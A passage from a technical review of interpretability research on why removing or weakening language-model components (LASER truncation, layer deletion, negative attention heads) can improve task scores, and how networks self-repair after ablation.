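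### Do rare facts gain or lose?

Sharma and colleagues found that truncating GPT-J helped most with facts that were rare in its training text. Merullo and colleagues found the opposite in OLMo-2, though their experiment differed in almost every respect. OLMo-2's accuracy barely changed on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on one of the rarest types, the names of companies' chief executives.

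| | LASER on GPT-J | Curvature edit on OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | The last of 28 | 23 to 25 of 32 |
| Matrices changed | One feed-forward input matrix | Six feed-forward input matrices |
| What remains | 1% of the rank | 60% of the curvature |
| How the edit was chosen | Highest accuracy on the same kind of question | Least recitation, with limited damage elsewhere |
| Accuracy on facts before the edit | 13% | 75% |
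| Rarest facts | Gained most | Lost most |

The selection rule probably matters most. LASER keeps whichever truncation gives the most correct answers, so it would reject one that wiped out more facts than it recovered. Merullo and colleagues chose their edit for its effect on recitation, so their search had no safeguard for facts. They also tried truncation by singular value, the same operation as LASER, and again chose the settings by their effect on recitation. This cut exact recitation to 3.0%, almost the same level as the curvature edit. The same operation can therefore help recall or harm memory, though they do not report what this version did to rare facts.

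The models' starting accuracies also matter. GPT-J got most of the questions wrong, often because it answered with a word like "the", so a truncation that suppressed such words could correct many answers and had few correct ones to spoil. OLMo-2 already answered three-quarters of its factual questions correctly, so a truncation could spoil more of them.

The two studies also measure rarity differently. Sharma and colleagues counted documents for each individual fact, and in their plot of accuracy against frequency, an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the model's top ten tokens. Suppressing a few common words could push a correct answer into the top ten without making it the model's top prediction. Merullo and colleagues ranked whole types of fact using earlier results from a different model, and they note that the order only roughly follows frequency.

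Both outcomes can occur even in a very simple model. Bernstein and colleagues analyse a linear model with r useful features and d useless ones that differ randomly between examples, like a barcode. With a limited number of examples, n, the model uses the barcodes to fit errors in the labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

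where V is the total variance of the label errors. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 200 barcode features, the reduction is about a quarter of V.

That formula assumes we know which features are the barcodes. A real edit must choose what to cut by the strength of each direction, and a weak useful feature can be indistinguishable from the barcodes. In this model, that happens when the feature's variance is below 1 + √(d / (n − r)), or about 1.45 in the example, where each barcode feature has a variance of 1. Cutting the weak directions then removes useful information along with the noise. Bernstein and colleagues show that keeping everything works best when few labels are wrong and a partial cut works best when many are.

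A rare fact resembles a weak useful feature. Removing the directions around it helps if they mostly interfere with the answer, and hurts if they store the fact. This is only an analogy, but it fits both results. A direct test would apply both methods to OLMo-2, count how often each fact appears in the model's training text, and report results separately for facts the model got right before the edit and facts it got wrong.

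### Memories that reuse reasoning

Doshi and colleagues' network stored the random answers in separate neurons, but networks do not always memorise this way. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. At first the network gave the correct answers to these sums, even though it had been shown only wrong ones. It memorised the wrong answers later.

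Even then, the network still computed the correct answer. Du and colleagues converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer. After the third of the four layers, the prediction matched the correct answer for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised answer for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The network stored the memorised wrong answers as slight changes to neurons it already used for addition, rather than in a separate set of neurons. For example, one neuron responded strongly to sums in certain ranges. After the network memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, that neuron's activation on this sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. Deleting such a neuron would damage both the memory and addition. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a copy of the network saved before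 it memorised the wrong answers sharply reduced recall of those answers and left addition intact.

In a second task, the network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", including some for which it had memorised wrong answers. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the residual stream, the network became worse at recalling these answers, even though it could have memorised them directly from the question, without identifying the mentor. Correct reasoning suffered more than recall did.

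Reciting memorised text may similarly depend on general abilities. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier research in which certain tokens in a passage's opening trigger parts of what follows, and the model fills the gaps using its general ability to predict language.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to force memorised text into separate weights during training. Repeated passages could change only one group of feed-forward neurons, and all other text could change only the rest. The resulting model was worse than a normally trained one even with all its neurons in place. The longer it trained, the more deleting the neurons reserved for repeated passages harmed its predictions on other text, although that text had never changed those neurons' weights.

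## Why would successful training leave a component that hurts a task?

Training on wrong labels can produce harmful weights, but a component can also hurt a task when every label is correct and training has reached the lowest possible loss. The component may be part of a compromise between tasks that need different things from the same input. It may also work well on inputs like those in training but badly when the inputs differ (distribution shift).

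### A compromise between two tasks

Nguyen and colleagues, whose search for harmful heads improved all twelve test scores, also analyse an artificial model simple enough for exact results. The model learns two tasks at once. Each input has three numbers, U, V and W, which are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A | U, V, 0 | bV |
| B | U, 0, W | aU + cW |

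The model must ignore U in task A and multiply it by a in task B. It has three attention heads, but its output simplifies to w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the three input numbers and each w is a coefficient that depends on the trained weights. The average squared errors are:

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training can set w₁ to b and w₂ to c, which suits both tasks. But the tasks share w₀, and the sum w₀² + (w₀ − a)² is smallest when w₀ is a/2. Each task then has an error of a²/4.

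If a = 2, training settles on w₀ = 1 and both errors are 1. The training loss is a quarter of their sum, or 0.5. Suppose one head supplies all of w₀ and nothing else. The table shows the effect of multiplying that head's output by a constant factor after training.

| Factor | Error on A | Error on B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (head removed) | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 (intact) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
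| 2 (head doubled) | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Removing the head makes the model perfect at task A, but task B loses three times as much as task A gains. The intact model is the best one for the two tasks together. Overfitting is not the cause, because the data contain no errors and training uses the exact average over all possible inputs.

### How one head comes to hold the shared feature

Reaching the lowest loss requires a specific total coefficient for each feature, but it doesn't determine how the heads divide that total. If all three heads held a share of every feature, removing one would also remove some of what task A needs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting from very small random weights, instead concentrates each feature in a single head.

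A head's contribution to a feature depends on four trained numbers:

contribution = o × v × tanh(q × k)

When the four numbers are small, this is roughly their product, and training changes each one at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. They therefore grow extremely slowly at first, then suddenly speed up. The first head to speed up soon supplies the whole coefficient. This removes the error that was driving the growth, so the other heads' numbers stop growing while they are still near their starting values.

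For example, suppose the four numbers for the shared feature all start at 0.012 in one head and 0.010 in another. With a = 2, each number u initially grows at a rate of about u³. The first head's numbers grow sharply after about 1 / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 3,470 units of training time, while the second head's would need 5,000. By then the second head's numbers have reached only about 0.018, so it contributes 0.018⁴, or about one ten-millionth. The first head learns practically the whole feature because its numbers started 20% larger.

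Each feature is equally likely to end up in any head, independently of the other features. The probability that the head with U has neither V nor W, the clean case in the table, is therefore (2/3)² = 4/9. Task A does not need W, so it benefits whenever U and V end up in different heads, which has a probability of 2/3.

### Does this happen in real models?

The proof assumes that the features are separate from the start, that the weight matrices are diagonal (so features cannot interact), that the initial weights are very small, and that every training step uses the exact average loss.

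The ban on interactions matters most. The third number in the input shows which task it belongs to, because it is 0 in task A and +1 or −1 in task B. A model that could multiply U by the square of the third number would get U in task B and 0 in task A, and could do both tasks perfectly. The tasks conflict only because this model is too limited to tell them apart. A transformer with feed-forward layers could learn to tell tasks apart, but it has far more of them and may not separate them all.

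Nguyen and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain the gains in Llama, Qwen and SmolLM3. They report each ablated model's accuracy only on the task used to choose which heads to remove. The theorem predicts that performance on some other task will get worse, so an obvious next step would be to test the model without its "harmful" arithmetic heads on programming and reading.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Each prompt gave a Pythia model four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether the sum is greater than 7, and asked it to label a fifth pair. Among the heads that respond to the labels, Wang distinguished "writers", which support the correct answer, from "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the three to six cancellers raised accuracy on 500 new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations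 of model and rule type.

In the smallest model, Wang then removed the same cancellers while the model completed pairs of opposites. Removing one group lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56, so that group was helping. This fits the compromise explanation, which predicts that a component can hurt one task and help another. But it doesn't show that training balanced these two tasks against each other, and the same group still did slight harm when the model named capitals.

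The accuracy gains are less convincing. The intact models scored only 55% to 61% on a task with two possible answers. If Wang drew the rules and number pairs evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on one type of rule and 71% on the other. The models scored 58% to 65% after the removal, so they may have given the common label more often without following the rules any better.

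### Layers that fail outside the training range

A conflict between tasks cannot explain every beneficial ablation, because some occur in networks that have learned only one task. Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, trained a 12-layer transformer to predict y for a new x from a prompt containing other points on a line y = ax + b. In training, a and b were always between −1 and 1. They then used TALE, the greedy method of deleting layers, to look for layers that hurt its predictions on lines from this range and from wider ones.

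| Range of a and b | Error of the intact network | Layers removed | Error after removal, as a share of intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000008 | 0 | 100% |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.0017 | 0 | 100% |
| −1.6 to 1.6 | 0.0042 | 1 | 94% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.0405 | 2 | 85% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 80% |
| −10 to 10 | 33.8 | 4 | 93% |

Two of the network's layers were essential for precise predictions inside the training range but slightly harmful outside it. Removing them reduced the error on the range from −2 to 2 from 0.0405 to 0.0344, but raised the error on familiar lines to 0.0118, almost 1,500 times that of the intact network. Removing any layer made the predictions on familiar lines worse.

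Inputs outside the familiar range do not always make a layer harmful. When a and b went up to 1.5, the intact network's error was about 200 times its error on familiar inputs, but removing a layer never reduced it. Even when removal helps, it restores little ability. On the widest range, the error was 34 for the intact network and 31 for the shortened one, while always answering zero would give about 44.

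The gains carry over to new ranges. Networks shortened for lines up to 2 or 3 also had errors 7% to 18% lower than the intact network's on every range from 4 to 10. A network trained with a different optimisation method showed much the same pattern. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layers.

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim and colleagues had already reported that some layers worsened the predictions of a network trained only on linear functions. They concluded that training on many tasks is not the only cause of unnecessary layers, but they did not separate familiar functions from unfamiliar ones.

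### The geometric explanation

Sharma, Naim and colleagues trace the harm to the vectors in the residual stream. Familiar inputs produce vectors with characteristic lengths, distances from one another and directions of variation, and each layer has learned to work with these vectors. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors that differ from this pattern. Some layers increase the difference, so removing them brings the vectors closer to what the later layers can handle.

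The best evidence comes from a network trained on values of x between 0 and 1 and tested on values between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. Sharma, Naim and colleagues compared how much the network's vectors vary in each direction for the training and test ranges, using a score that is zero if the patterns are identical. At the last layer the score was 0.64, compared with 0.13 for two samples from the training range. Removing the first layer reduced the score to 0.52 and cut the prediction error by 43%.

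They repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Removing a layer reduced the error in nine cases, and in the same nine it made the pattern of variation more like the familiar one. A perfect match would occur by chance only once in 220 times. But if removing any one of nine layers helps, the harm is hardly confined to a few layers.

Other parts of the geometric argument are weaker. Sharma, Naim and colleagues argue that removal aligns the vectors with the familiar pattern rather than merely shrinking them. Their evidence is an experiment in which removal increased the distances between vectors according to the text, but decreased them according to the caption of the corresponding plot.

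A layer's behaviour can also depend on the input. In a Llama model trained further on mathematics, the third layer typically multiplied the length of a vector by 1.2 on maths questions and by 8.5 on questions about religion. Yet for the religion questions, TALE removed layer 25, which multiplied the length by only 1.09, and kept the third layer, so strong amplification is a poor guide to which layers do harm.

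### Turning a layer down

To test whether the amount a layer adds to the residual stream causes the harm, Sharma, Naim and colleagues reduced it gradually:

new stream = old stream + α × (what the layer adds)

The researchers varied the strength, α, of one layer that TALE had selected in the maths-trained Llama and measured accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU. With α = 1 the layer works normally, and with α = 0 it has no effect.

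| α | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 36.7 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 38.9 |

They argue that the nearly steady rise rules out explanations that depend on a layer disappearing abruptly. However, all six scores are multiples of 1/270, and MMLU's high-school mathematics test has 270 questions, so the whole rise is six more correct answers, from 99 to 105.

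Even a clear rise would not favour the geometric explanation over a compromise between tasks, because turning down the shared head in the example with a = 2 also reduces the error on task A gradually. The test can show that a layer's contribution is harmful, but it can't show what causes the harm.

In a second test, Sharma, Naim and colleagues kept layer 24 but tried to undo its effect. They found the matrix that best approximates what the layer does to its input, then applied the inverse of that matrix immediately after the layer. Accuracy was 36.0% for the intact model, 37.8% without the layer and 37.5% with the layer followed by the inverse matrix. Randomly rotating the vectors, which kept their lengths about the same, reduced accuracy almost to chance.

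When they extended this to all five layers that TALE had selected, the inverses added 3.1 points. Removing the layers had added 7.4, so their description of the result as "largely restored" is too generous. Undoing a layer's effect is also another way of removing the layer, so the similar results are not surprising and don't show which property of the vectors matters.

### Specialists in mathematics and code

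Only their developers know exactly what most language models were trained on, so it is difficult to say which questions are unfamiliar to a model. Sharma, Naim and colleagues therefore made specialist models by further training Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights that anyone can download. They trained one version of each on maths problems and another on programming tasks. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent before and after TALE.

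| Specialist | Own subject | MMLU maths | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 87.5 → 87.5 | 36.7 → 44.1 | BoolQ: 83.7 → 86.7 |
| Llama, code | 55.0 → 51.0 | 43.0 → 45.4 | School computing: 74 → 78; college computing: 53 → 61 |
| GPT-OSS, maths | 94.0 → 94.0 | 47.0 → 54.0 | BoolQ: 93 → 94 |
| GPT-OSS, code | 81.0 → 78.0 | 41.0 → 44.6 | School computing: 85 → 88; college computing: 78 → 81 |

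No removal improved any specialist's score in its own subject, while every other score rose. The table marks the code specialists' falls of 3 and 4 points as cases where no removal helped, but those falls must come from shortened models. This pattern is what we would expect from distribution shift, and it holds for two very different sizes of model.

It is less clear which tests are unfamiliar, because the table and the text classify them differently. For the GPT-OSS maths specialist, the table lists MATH500, a set of competition problems, as the familiar test and MMLU maths as an unfamiliar one. The text treats MMLU maths as familiar and the whole of MMLU as unfamiliar. If MMLU maths is familiar, the table's 7-point gain on it contradicts the claim that removal helps only on unfamiliar inputs.

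If the table is right, mathematics questions count as unfamiliar to a mathematics specialist. The format may be unfamiliar rather than the subject, since the specialist learned to write out solutions and on MMLU it has to choose among four options. That would also explain how the Llama specialist could get 87.5% on competition problems and only 36.7% on high-school questions. Removing layers may have helped it choose an option without making it better at mathematics.

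This explanation also risks being circular. Sharma, Naim and colleagues suppose that when removal improves an ordinary model they have not trained further, it moves the vectors towards a familiar pattern that they cannot observe. If a successful removal counts as evidence that the questions were unfamiliar, no result could count against the explanation. To test it, researchers need a measure of familiarity that they can calculate before removing anything.

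### Does removal only undo damage from further training?

Training a model on one subject often makes it worse at others. Sharma, Naim and colleagues used LoRA, a method that adds a low-rank change to each selected weight matrix and trains only that change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that LoRA training on maths or code still causes some forgetting, though generally less than training all the weights. Such forgetting could partly explain the specialists' low MMLU scores, and TALE might just be deleting the layers it damaged most.

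Other methods can repair this kind of damage without deleting layers. *LiNeS* (2024) shrinks the changes that further training made to a model's early layers, which restores most of the lost performance on other tasks while preserving the new skill. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) gets a similar benefit by scaling down "intruder dimensions", which are prominent new directions that the training added to a weight matrix. In both cases, part of the change made by training harmed other tasks and was unnecessary for the new one.

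Sharma, Naim and colleagues do not give the specialists' scores from before the extra training, which would show how much damage there was to repair. GPT-OSS scored 85.9% to 90.0% on MMLU in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), far above the maths specialist's 47.0% on the maths questions. But OpenAI tested all subjects and let the model reason before answering, so the gap could come mostly from these differences in testing.

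Damage from further training cannot be the whole explanation. The networks that learned straight lines had no further training, and some of their layers were still harmful outside the training range. TALE also raised BoolQ accuracy from 82.4% to 87.6% in a Llama 3.1 8B that had not become a maths specialist, a larger gain than the specialist's 3.0 points. The specialist's score before removal was 83.7%, so its maths training does not seem to have damaged this ability at all. (Meta had already trained this version of Llama to follow instructions, and damage from that stage remains possible.)

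The damage explanation is more plausible for MMLU maths. A direct test would be to restore the selected layers to their state before the maths training instead of deleting them. If accuracy rose by the same 7.4 points, the extra training would be the cause. If only deletion helped, the original layers must have hurt accuracy on these questions too.

### How the predictions differ

The table compares three explanations: a compromise between tasks, distribution shift, and a learned word association that outweighs the answer, which is how Chen and colleagues explain "Madrid is located in". In each case, removing a component has improved performance on one task.

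| | Compromise | Distribution shift | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the original training data | Average loss rises, although one of the trained tasks improves | Error rises | Average loss rises, but falls where the association is wrong |
| Other tasks | Those that need the component get worse | Other unfamiliar ones may improve | Those where the association is right get worse |
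| After further training on the improved task | Removal stops helping | Removal stops helping | Removal stops helping if the new examples contradict the association |

Under all three explanations, removing the component should raise the average loss on data like the training data. GPT-J's slightly worse perplexity after LASER is therefore compatible with any of them.

Further training doesn't separate them well either. Naim and colleagues applied TALE to models before and after training them on the task. The table gives the gain from removing layers, in percentage points.

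| Model and task | Gain before training on the task | Gain after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Winogrande | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | 22.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Winogrande | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MMLU | 8.5 | 0.7 |

Every gain shrank. All three explanations predict this, but it would also happen if training taught the models the answer format. None of the gains disappeared, which conflicts with the claim in *TAPIOCA* that removal does not help on familiar data. The conflict is mild, because five of the six remaining gains are below two points and the sixth probably comes from a test of only about 89 questions. The training may also have stopped before the models had fully adapted.

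Results on other tasks are more informative. A compromise explains the cancellers that help with antonyms better than distribution shift does. Sharma, Naim and colleagues provide evidence for distribution shift, reporting that a Llama model shortened for high-school mathematics also improved on high-school computer science, from 66% to 68%. The computer science test has 100 questions, so the model answered two more correctly.

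The word-association explanation is nearly a special case of compromise. In the artificial task that Chen and colleagues designed, predicting the noise token and predicting the target could count as two tasks with conflicting answers. The word-association explanation differs by adding that the component makes its prediction from the last word or a few words. Testing that claim requires looking at the component's output across many prompts, as well as measuring accuracy.

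Strengthening a component could reveal more about why it hurts a task than removing it would. In the two-task model, doubling the shared head eliminates the error on task B. If a real head is harmful because training compromised between tasks, doubling its output should improve the task it serves, and a search across many tasks could find that task. For example, doubling a head that favours "the" should improve predictions wherever "the" is correct. If distribution shift is the only problem, the component is already well adjusted for familiar inputs, so doubling it should worsen predictions on those inputs and improve none of the familiar tasks.

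## How does the rest of the network respond when a part is removed?

The Madrid example removed one component and held the others fixed, but in a real network, removing a component also changes the outputs of later ones. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines what the component contributed with how the rest of the network responds to its absence. A component can also make the right answer less likely on one task and still improve the model's predictions overall, so even an accurate measurement of its effect on that task can be misleading.

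### Heads that oppose the correct name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, performs the name task that Chen and colleagues used to test Pythia. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 on average.

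To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads in layers 9 and 10, this sharply reduced the correct name's lead. These "name mover heads" attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Replacing the contribution of head 7 in layer 10 or head 10 in layer 11 increased the lead. These "negative name mover heads" also attend to names, but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

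Removing a negative head is a beneficial ablation when measured by the logit difference. It can barely improve accuracy, because the intact model gets only 0.7% of the sentences wrong. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative heads help the model "hedge", which would reduce its loss when it makes a mistake. The model makes almost no mistakes on these sentences, so hedging would lower the logit difference with little benefit.

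### How copy suppression works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 of layer 10 on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and" as an example:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text, here "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for other continuations, such as "war".

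Some of the evidence comes directly from the weights, which McDougall and colleagues used to calculate how the head would treat each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the residual stream predicts the token, the head attends to that token more than to any other.

They also sampled real predictions from the 5% where the head reduced the loss most. All three steps occurred in 80% of the sample. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output probabilities remained.

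That last figure is less specific to this head than it sounds, because each half of the procedure, used alone, also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads. The three steps are also incomplete, because something in the stream besides the predicted token must help guide the head's attention. When the researchers calculated that attention from the predicted token alone, they preserved only 25% of the head's effect, or 61% after adjustments.

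The tokens the head suppresses least are mostly grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "in", so copy suppression is a different phenomenon from the contest between "the" and "Spain".

### Why lowering a good guess can help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model copies a word from earlier in the text and the copied word is right 70% of the time. The model gives the copied word a probability of 0.95 without a negative head and 0.80 with one. When the copied word is wrong, assume that one other word is correct and receives all the remaining probability.

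| | Log-loss when the copy is right | Log-loss when the copy is wrong | Average log-loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head present | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 70% |
| Head removed | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.93 | 70% |

Removing the head doesn't change accuracy, because the copied word ranks first either way. It raises the correct token's probability in 70% of cases but increases the average loss by almost half. A test containing only cases where the copied word is correct would show nothing but improvement, and the sentences about Mary and John are close to such a test.

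The real head similarly reduces GPT-2's loss on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it harms almost as many predictions as it helps. Two other heads, in layers 8 and 9, harm most predictions but still reduce the loss on average. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

Almost any of these late heads could therefore look harmful on some set of questions. Testing on held-out questions guards against heads that look harmful by chance, but not against this problem, because the held-out questions come from the same narrow task as those used to search for harmful heads.

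The reason negative heads form is less clear. One possibility is that they reduce overconfidence. A plot by McDougall and colleagues shows that head 7 of layer 10 stands out for doing this in GPT-2. If the plot is right, removing the head's direct effect should make the model more overconfident, but they write that it makes the model underconfident. They also suggest that such heads may form to counteract simple copying by earlier heads. A third possibility is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which biases it towards repeating the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show a weaker form of copy suppression.

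Negative heads suppress copying, so they do harm when the copied answer is right. They are almost the reverse of the false induction heads that Halawi and colleagues found in GPT-J, which copy labels from the prompt and do harm when those labels are false. Which kind of head looks defective in a test therefore depends on whether copying from the prompts gives the right answer.

### Measuring self-repair

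When Wang and colleagues next removed all three name mover heads at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential "backup name mover heads". Self-repair is the general term for when later components change in a way that makes up for part of what an ablation removed. It may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove most attention heads one at a time but not all at once.

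Measuring self-repair requires two quantities. A component's direct effect is what it adds to a token's logit by itself, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter removes the component and lets the later ones respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

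self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit instead rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much later components make up for the removal of a single head. They tested several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, later components made up for part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a head that supported the correct token improved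 the prediction.

### Where the repair comes from

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-weight Google DeepMind model as it completed statements of fact. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, lowered it less once the disabled layer had stopped promoting that prediction.

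Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But the DeepMind model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it.

The feed-forward layers' response shows that "repair" can be misleading. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one cancels 70% of whatever the first adds. Removing the early component also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference is measured as self-repair, although no other component has replaced the early one. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of GPT-2's self-repair on the name task to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name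 movers are removed.

Single neurons can account for much of this effect. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, Rushing and Nanda found that the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the stream's vector by a factor, S, that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more:

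change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

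Rescaling can raise the correct token's logit even when the removed head had been supporting that token. This sometimes happened when one head was zeroed in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where rescaling was the only possible response. However, this final rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor (once they are centred on zero), so it cannot change which token ranks first and cannot explain a gain in accuracy.

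### Does the network detect the damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the signal separating the two answers. They varied this signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral one (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component supported the right answer:

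contribution = b + γλ

Here b and γ are constants for each component. Ahmad and colleagues found that contributions changed roughly in a straight line as the signal changed. A backup component that switched on only after the signal had disappeared would instead have a flat contribution that then jumped. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, and the researchers call them counterweights. Suppose that b is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral, so it appears to compensate for the lost signal even though b and γ stay the same.

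Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They chose components whose outputs favoured or opposed words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. On GPT-2's name task, three of the ten heads they could test did not fit the rule. Rescaling is a separate mechanism. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in their audit, but they replaced the signal with another value instead of deleting it, and a replacement need not shorten the stream's vector.

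The idea fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. The name movers therefore already restrain the backup heads in the intact model, and removing the name movers lifts that restraint.

Opposition between components is also common when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2, which means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first if both have the same length.

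A layer's correction gets stronger as the previous layer's output gets larger, so skipping a layer also weakens the next layer's correction. This pattern develops during training. GPT-2 lacks it but still shows self-repair on the name task, so self-repair does not depend on this pattern.

Recovery from damaged input is a related ability. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a small 10-layer transformer without feed-forward layers to continue number sequences, using only intact sequences. It still got about half the answers right when they corrupted 40% of the numbers in the prompt. The uncorrupted numbers still reveal the rule, and by the fourth or fifth layer the model's answer depended mainly on the residual stream at those numbers' positions.

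Disabling all eight heads in one layer also left accuracy close to normal on average across the layers. One layer could still be essential, because even a complete failure in one layer out of ten would lower the average by only a tenth. Corrupting the prompt leaves every component working, so the experiment is weak evidence of how components respond to each other's absence. Like the DeepMind model, it does show that a network can tolerate damage without being trained on simulated damage.

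### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the name task to test whether self-repair depends on model size in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In each model, they zeroed or weakened the heads that copy the correct name until those heads lost about 0.8 of their direct contribution to that name's lead. They then repeated the test with the main backup heads and two copy-suppressing heads fixed at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond. The table shows the results on 2,000 sentences not used to choose the heads.

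| Model size | Direct contribution lost | Change in the lead, responses allowed | Change in the lead, responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 | −0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 | −1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 | −0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

In the three smallest models, disabling heads that support the correct name increased its lead. When the other heads could not respond, the lead fell in every model, so the increase came from their response. The total effect alone would make the disabled heads seem slightly harmful in those three models.

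The two largest models made up for only about a third of the loss, partly because copy suppression is weaker in them, so there is less of it to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, copy suppression takes away an amount equal to about 25% of the correct name's lead, compared with 5% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Backup heads still matter in the largest model, where holding only those heads fixed increased the fall in the lead from 0.58 to 0.88.

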